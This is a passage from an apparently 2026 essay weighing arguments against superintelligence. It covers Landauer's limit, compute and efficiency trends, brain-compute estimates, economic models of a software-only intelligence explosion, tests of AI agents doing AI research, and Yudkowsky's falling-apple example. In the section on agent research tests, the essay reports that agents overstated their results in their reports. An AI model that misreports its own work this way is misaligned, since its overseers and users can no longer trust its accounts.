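Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

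Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips had the computing power of over 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts per H100 equivalent, or 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP at full speed, which is about 230 million times the minimum for one bit.

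But engineers can't hope to make chips 230 million times more efficient, partly because a FLOP erases far more than one bit. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers contains roughly a thousand logic gates, each of which erases about one bit, so the like-for-like gap is closer to 230,000.

Thermal noise narrows the gap further. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and the chance that this flips a bit held in place by energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum, the chance is one half, which would make the bit useless. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors that switch 10⁹ times a second has 10²⁰ chances of an error every second. To keep errors below one a second, E has to be about 46kT, which is 66 times the minimum. That leaves a gap of a factor of about 3,500.

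Landauer's limit covers only the energy needed to erase a bit. Sending a bit across a chip also takes energy, and more of it the farther the bit travels. Transistors also leak current when they are idle. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the minimum energy needed for switching, wiring and leakage together. They concluded that CMOS chips, the kind in use today, could become about 200 times more efficient than the best processors in 2023. The estimate is rough, and chipmakers have made some of that improvement since then.

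Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a computer that could run every step backwards would avoid it. Such reversible computers are still prototypes, and they would have to run slowly to save much energy.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, extends Landauer's limit from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. Fagan defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. This definition ties intelligence to physics, as Dettmers does, but it applies equally to nerve cells and silicon and doesn't imply that either is close to the physical limit. One can therefore accept the first step of Dettmers's argument without concluding anything about whether AI is about to stop improving.

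### How much computing does a brain do?

Dettmers compares the limits of chips to the limits of brains. He argues that an animal's food supply limits how many neurons it can have. Humans got around part of this limit by cooking, but if human brains were any bigger, a pregnant woman could not digest enough food for both her own brain and her baby's. So he thinks that human intelligence has reached a physical limit and that digital computing is close to one too.

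Thagard made a similar point about food. The reply to Chirimuuta also applies to it, because a company can supply a computer with far more power than an animal can supply its brain. Colossus 2 draws about as much power as 55 million human brains.

In a 2015 essay, Dettmers estimated that matching a brain would take 10²¹ FLOP per second, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. For each neuron at each moment, he multiplied the number of synapses on it, the number of branches that receive its signals, and 25 combinations of recent moments.

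Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, objected in 2021 that these numbers shouldn't all be multiplied. Most synapses aren't on any given branch, so a simulation doesn't need a separate calculation for every pairing of synapse and branch. It can work out what happens at each synapse, total the results for each branch, and combine the branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 50 branches, this takes about 10,050 calculations instead of 500,000. The simulation can also keep a running summary of the last few moments instead of going back over them each time. And most synapses are silent most of the time. With these changes, Byrnes's total was about 50,000 times lower, or 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He meant only to show that the argument for 10²¹ fails, and he warned readers not to treat the lower figure as his own estimate of what a brain needs.

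The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating how much computing power it takes to do what a brain does in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Most estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that it would take more than 10²¹.

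Landauer's limit also makes it hard to believe that a brain performs 10²¹ FLOP per second. At that rate, the brain's 17 watts would provide 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, only about six times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Even an ideal chip running at that rate would need well over a hundred times the brain's power if it erased a thousand bits per operation. Dettmers's number could still be the computing speed needed to simulate a brain in a certain way, but AI developers aren't trying to do that.

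Hardware has now reached both estimates, at least at peak speed. A single H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Their combined peak would be 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, more than Dettmers said a brain needs. At 20 percent utilization they would reach about a third of his figure, and they are spread across many sites and jobs. Still, one company is now close to a total that was supposed to rule out a singularity for a century.

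### More chips, better chips and better use of chips

Computing power can grow because companies install more chips, because each chip is better, or because people get more useful work out of the same chip. Dettmers's third step is about better chips, so evidence about total computing power can easily make that step look stronger or weaker than it is.

OpenAI is the only leading AI company to have disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimates of its computing power gives a rough idea of how much is due to better chips:

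| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 1,100 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Its electrical power supply grew about 9.5-fold, while its computing per watt grew only about 1.7-fold. The efficiency estimate is uncertain because the figure for 2023 is heavily rounded, but most of the growth clearly came from buying more hardware and electricity.

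Data on the largest single sites show a similar trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled about every ten months. These rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40 percent a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that better chips played a larger role over a longer period. The performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 and the performance of each chip by about as much. Dettmers's claim that GPUs no longer improve may still hold despite these gains, because it is about performance *per cost*, and newer chips are also bigger and more expensive.

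He attributes the gains since 2018 to features that engineers could add only once, including specialized circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory placed close to the processor, and less precise arithmetic. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for example, roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to move, and going from 8 to 4 does so again. This can't continue for long, because a number needs at least one bit, and models already lose accuracy below four.

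Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the number of AI agents the world's chips could run at the same time grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The difference came mostly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory and better connections with one another. Engineers therefore made progress on moving data, which Dettmers says is the obstacle.

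The same study also gives him some support. According to iXBT's Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI calculates that one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, has 8 times the agent capacity of the older H200, but that the next generation, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 on a real model, the chip delivered about half of what the calculation predicted.

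Nvidia itself reports a much larger gain, with Vera Rubin doing up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300. But that is the best result, on one model, at a high speed for each user, where the older system performs particularly poorly. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the results were still awaiting outside review. The 2.2 figure is the better guide to typical use, though "up to 30" shows how much the gain can depend on the job. Even a gain of 2.2 times in one generation exceeds Dettmers's prediction of no meaningful gains.

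The supply of new chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but can't rule out that they reflect chance or a pause before the next generation of chips arrives.

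Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) offers a good explanation for the early surge. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. An industry can do this only once. (The essay says that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which seems too high. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, it would be less than 200-fold.)

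Several inputs are now scarce. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, so AI can't keep expanding for much longer by taking memory from phones and laptops. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five of the largest builders of data centers would soon spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in. They can borrow to cover the difference, but only for a while.

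### What the machines could do in 2026

Dettmers predicted that scaling would last only until the end of 2026 or 2027, so his deadline hasn't fully passed. If he is right, there should be some sign of a plateau by now.

METR's measurements show no ceiling. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as before. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

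*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how imprecise these numbers have become, with a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model passes if it succeeds half the time, which few employers would accept. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also argues that tasks a computer can mark are tidier than real work. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

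This is a serious objection to treating 27 hours as the length of job one can safely hand to an AI. But whether progress has plateaued depends on the trend, and the companies' figures are rising too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) offers a better reply on Dettmers's behalf in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that a rising time horizon doesn't show what caused the rise. Many recent gains probably came from giving models tools, such as programs that run and check their code. If so, the measurements aren't evidence that scaling still works as well as it used to, and Dettmers could be right about scaling. He would still be wrong about superintelligence if other methods can keep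 raising what the same chips can do.

### How near is the limit?

The case for a ceiling is more convincing when it concerns how fast AI can grow. In 2024 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the most advanced AI would use 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, the latter being about a fifth of average US electricity use. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) accepted that AI would soon outsmart people but dismissed this schedule as absurd. Making more of an advanced product requires making more of everything that goes into it, and mines, factories and permits take years.

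If the power record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 946 megawatts, it will reach 10 gigawatts in the middle of 2029 and 100 gigawatts in the spring of 2032. Aschenbrenner's dates are therefore a year or two too early even if growth doesn't slow, and scarce memory and money are good reasons to expect that it will. Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts also relied on hardware trends, so a slowdown would count against forecasts of that kind.

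Slower efficiency gains would delay reaching the physical limit but wouldn't lower it. If computing per watt keeps improving by 40 percent a year, the 200-fold gain that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu thought possible would take about 16 years from 2023. At 10 percent a year, it would take more than 50. Chipmakers might also give up long before they reach the physical limit because the last improvements cost too much. That would be the kind of limit Dettmers describes.

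A ceiling would rule out superintelligence only if it were lower than the computing power a superintelligence needs, and nobody knows how much that is. Dettmers's essay gives no figure. His 2015 essay did give one for a human brain, and the world's chips have passed it. He has shown that exponential growth in hardware must end and that some of the easiest gains are already behind us. To conclude that "superintelligence is a fantasy", he would also need to show that the chips available when growth ends couldn't run one with any software.

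## Can software improve itself without new hardware?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of three to ten each year. People did most of the research behind that improvement. If AI systems took over the research, the result might be a *software-only intelligence explosion*, driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

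AI systems already help improve AI software in small ways. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system based on a language model, which found improvements that cut language model training time by 1 percent. For savings like this to lead to an intelligence explosion, each one would have to make the next come sooner.

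### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Good's argument assumed that designers' ability would keep up with the difficulty of the next design. The computer scientist Toby Walsh questioned this in 2016. He expected the early gains to be easy and the later ones hard, so that a system might improve itself infinitely many times without ever passing some limit. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, but it takes about 10⁴³ terms to reach 100, so a total can be unlimited without growing explosively. How far and how fast a system improves therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

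Economists measure this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency has doubled when, for example, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. Cumulative effort means all the work done so far, not the size of the current staff. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Then:

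1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

This factor is 0.89 if r is 1.2, and 1.35 if r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
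| 2nd | 89 days | 135 days |
| 3rd | 79 days | 181 days |
| 4th | 71 days | 244 days |
| 5th | 63 days | 328 days |
| 10th | 35 days | 1,449 days |

If r is 0.7, software keeps improving, but the tenth doubling takes four years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 100 days. If r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency would become infinite in about 917 days. That is impossible, so r can't stay above 1 forever.

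In practice, twice as many researchers don't get twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same computers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accounts for this. On its middle assumptions, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 11 percent without the adjustment. The threshold for acceleration is still r = 1.

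As Davidson and Houlden point out, no program could make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Nobody knows how far software can improve, but they guess that it could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI first takes over all AI research. They base this partly on human learning, which takes the equivalent of perhaps 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime. If training the first AI of this kind takes 10²⁸ operations, matching human learning would already be a 10,000-fold gain, and human learning is probably far from perfect.

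In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is a 10¹⁰-fold gain away, r reaches 1 after a nearly 50-fold gain, and progress slows from then on.

### Estimates of r

Most estimates of r divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for several areas of AI in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They got a range of 1 to 4, which made a software-only explosion look plausible.

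Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, started with a single measurement and adjusted it. Epoch AI had found that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They changed this figure in five steps:

1. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
2. They raised it to 4, because developers also improve models after the main training.
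3. They lowered it to 3, because the computing power for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware.
5. They lowered it to 1.2, because returns will probably get worse as the field matures.

The steps are reasonable, but r ends up so close to 1 that small changes matter. For the first step, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2. Small machine-learning experiments had suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity had suggested 2.5. With 1.7 and the other steps unchanged, r would be about 1.0. Their own range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

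They then simulated what would happen if 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every researcher at an AI company. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that this would squeeze at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in at least ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Much of this speed comes from the switch to AI researchers, which they expect to immediately make software progress about eight times faster. Whether r is above or below 1 affects only what happens after that. An r of 0.9 would rule out an explosion but still allow a burst of very fast progress before it slowed down.

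Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also made estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), though, as the title suggests, they don't think such estimates can settle the matter. The table compares these figures with an earlier one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

| Source | Type of software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
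| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1–4 |

Only the range for language models and the one from Eth and Davidson stay at or above 1. All these figures come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that if experiments drive much of the progress, and better software doesn't make them much cheaper, a model based on research labor alone will overstate the case for an explosion.

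### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

An AI researcher with an idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. Or they might choose which ideas to test so carefully, and learn so much from small tests, that they would hardly need more chips.

Economists describe such cases with a *CES production function*, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Whitfill and Wu use this version:

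F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labor, human or artificial. The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of computing power relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If the price of computing falls by 1 percent relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more computing per researcher.

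Suppose the weights are equal (γ = ½) and K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1. Adding researchers then raises L while K stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, F = 1/(½ + 1/(2L)). As L grows, the second term approaches zero and F approaches 2. If σ is 0.8, F = (½ + ½L^(−¼))^(−4), which approaches 2⁴, or 16.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
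| 10,000 times as many | 2.00 | 10.9 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed hardware puts a ceiling on research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling and the outcome depends on the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1.

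### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing changed with wages and the price of computing, and calculated σ in two ways.

In the first, research needs raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Buyers do this when one input can easily replace another, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

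In the second, research needs experiments at close to the scale of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. This estimate is −0.10, a negative value that the theory doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

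So the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. The first calculation is closer to the truth if a small test can show how an idea will work in a large model, and the second is closer if only a large test can.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the number stayed the same while the companies hired thousands of people, a σ of zero would imply that most of the new researchers were useless, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development computing for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments.

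The first estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. The practical difference might be small for a long time, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still let unlimited researchers raise output about 300-fold.

Researchers' guesses are more favorable to an explosion. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers thought that with a tenth of the computing power, their progress would slow by only 40 percent. But in an explosion, the AI systems doing the research would each have to manage with far less computing power than that. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on whether labor can substitute for computing power inconclusive. They suggest an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labor and computing power, though this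 would be expensive.

Fixed hardware might also limit which algorithms are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If the best new algorithms help only on larger computers, AI researchers could keep inventing them but gain little until someone built those computers.

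### Estimates from 2026

In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers are equivalent to one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

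For an intelligence explosion, AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve fast enough. If AI only needs less computing power for the tasks it already does, the tasks it can't do limit progress, because people still have to do them. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more of them. Each kind of progress has its own r, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens.

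Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, which has been growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. For the range of tasks AI can do, the estimated return is 3.45. This estimate relies on METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 of its test tasks, which imply that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The 3.45 estimate is probably less reliable than the 1.07 because real research may well contain more long, messy tasks than METR's tests do.

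An intelligence explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability, because the simulations only combine uncertain published estimates. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the result applies only if Whitfill and Wu's second calculation is wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI research speeds up with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out at about 9 percent a point, and such self-reports are probably too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't self-sustaining yet, though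 the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

The 15 percent threshold depends on their assumption that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop might already be self-sustaining. As with the estimates of r, the result is too close to the threshold to tell whether the loop sustains itself.

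### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence depends on many outside things besides chips. He thought intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and situation, so a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. Even in ordinary surroundings, he argued, people with extraordinary IQs seldom achieve extraordinary things, because their circumstances limit what they can do.

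Chollet added that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He argued that no single person could have invented all this, so a single AI couldn't redesign itself into a superintelligence either. Civilization does improve itself, but slowly. Chollet argued that science has made roughly linear progress while using exponentially more people and money, much as Dettmers later said of AI.

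Yudkowsky replied that year that this argument would prove too much. Humans and chimpanzees live on the same planet, yet humans have done things that no chimpanzee could do, including in places for which neither species evolved, so he concluded that brains matter a great deal even when the surroundings are the same. He has also long argued that the history of science is a poor guide because human brains stayed the same throughout it, whereas the researchers in an intelligence explosion would get better.

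Yudkowsky seems right about the chimpanzees. A chimpanzee surrounded by libraries doesn't become a physicist, whereas an AI system can read the books and start from what civilization already knows. But his comparison shows only that a better brain can do more, not that a brain can quickly improve itself, and evolution took millions of years to improve the human one.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, so it did not depend on what civilization knew about Go. But it could test each idea by playing another game, which took very little computing. An AI needs a lot of chips to test a new way of training large models, so for AI research Chollet's point about surroundings becomes the question of how large σ is. His point about slow science becomes the question of whether r is below 1. These versions are better than the original argument because researchers can measure σ and r.

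### AI doing AI research in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI restated on its website that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

AI companies' own tests show that the automation is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for its 2025 models. Test problems differ from those that come up in training a real language model, so good results don't mean that AI could run such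 a project.

Using AI agents for research also takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the agents very useful. But if the stock of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI of whether AI agents can come up with new research ideas, as opposed to doing a researcher's tasks. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The human method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's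 improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The agents overstated these results in their reports.

This was a single problem, and the human method was presumably one of the better ideas of its year, so most human researchers might have failed too. But an AI that replaces a company's whole research staff would have to come up with such ideas at least occasionally.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested judgment more broadly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and the papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI, and neither spent even half the money. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help,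 but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers rejected them.

The agents were bad at deciding which ideas deserved more computing power and at giving up on those that weren't working. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers, but the agents largely failed to fix them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, these weaknesses matter a lot when hardware is fixed. A researcher who can't recognize a dead end will waste experiments, which makes it harder for AI labor to replace computing power.

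Similar problems appeared in ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, where AI can pick every apple up to a certain height. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents improve a small training program by themselves, the changes that worked were mostly small adjustments to its settings. The gains were real, but the supply of such easy improvements is limited. To keep going, the agents will need to find harder ones, and adding more agents of the same kind won't help with that.

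Cunningham and colleagues expect such progress to come in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other step costs as much as before. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most with steps like these, because checking whether a program runs faster is quick. Finding out whether a new design for a large model is good takes much longer.

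## Can reasoning replace experiment?

An AI system that studies AI can run its experiments on the chips it already has. A system that studied ageing would need cells, animals and eventually people, and would have to wait for the results. How much this would slow it down depends on how far better reasoning can make up for missing observations.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars start to flicker in a pattern. The people of Earth, whose average IQ is 140, work out that someone outside their universe is sending them pictures, one every ten years. By the fifth picture, they understand the physics of the senders' world well enough to predict almost exactly what they will see.

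Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He hedges this more than people who repeat it usually do. The theory would perhaps rank below Newton's but would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He says only that the superintelligence "might" guess it from the first frame, if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it, but he thinks the limit is far above anything people achieve.

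A webcam typically takes 30 frames a second, so the third frame comes 1/15 of a second after the first. If the apple starts from rest, it falls

d = ½gt² = ½ × 9.8 × (1/15)² ≈ 0.022 metres,

or about 2 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by at most about one part in a billion. Over 2 centimetres, that is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is about 50 million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help much, because an observer who didn't already know the strength of gravity would put the difference down to slightly stronger or weaker gravity. In fact, three frames can't even show that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, since some constant acceleration will fit any three positions.

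It is one thing to think of a hypothesis and another to have evidence for it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes the difference exact. Writing GR for general relativity and N for Newton's theory:

P(GR | frames) / P(N | frames) = P(GR) / P(N) × P(frames | GR) / P(frames | N)

The last fraction is almost exactly 1 because both theories predict the same pixels, so the odds between them are the same after the third frame as before the first. A superintelligence could still prefer the theory with the shorter description, but which description is shorter depends on the language used. Leike and Hutter found this problem with AIXI's reference machine.

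Yudkowsky's literal claim still holds. A mind that worked through every fairly simple theory would eventually come across general relativity, and the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had developed the necessary geometry decades before Einstein used it. But then the apple contributes very little. Engineers who design satellite navigation have to correct the satellites' clocks for relativity, and they couldn't work out which correction to make from a long list of possible theories. Even the people in the story don't rely on thought alone. Once they can access the senders' internet, they read physics papers and learn from the senders' experiments.

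### What a video leaves out

The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the same example in 2023 as a claim about what a superintelligence would have good reason to believe. The physicist grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot very quickly. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, for example, the shift in its markings would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. But each further frame of the same fall adds less information than the one before.

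titotal's main objection is that the video shows an acceleration without showing its cause. Newton's theory says that masses attract each other. In a video of two falling apples, though, both speed up downwards and neither moves visibly towards the other. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds with no other forces, each would move about a nanometre, roughly the width of ten atoms. (titotal gives the width of one atom, apparently after forgetting to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

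To explain the apple's fall by attraction, the superintelligence would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple was just out of view. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Some readers replied that the light in the picture would be more useful than the fall. Shadows on the apple and drops of water on its skin might reveal the laws of electromagnetism, which led Einstein to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam records only three filtered brightness values at each point, which isn't enough to reconstruct a spectrum. Others pointed out that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. But a theory has to predict the pixels, so it also needs a description of the camera, the apple and the planet, which takes far more space than the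 laws of physics. One reader thought general relativity a perfectly natural hypothesis but declined to defend the three-frame example, saying that nothing important depended on it.

titotal had also played a trick. The apple and the grass in the post's illustrations came from computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Someone who deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them. This seems to me the best argument in the exchange, because it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

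### Waiting for cells

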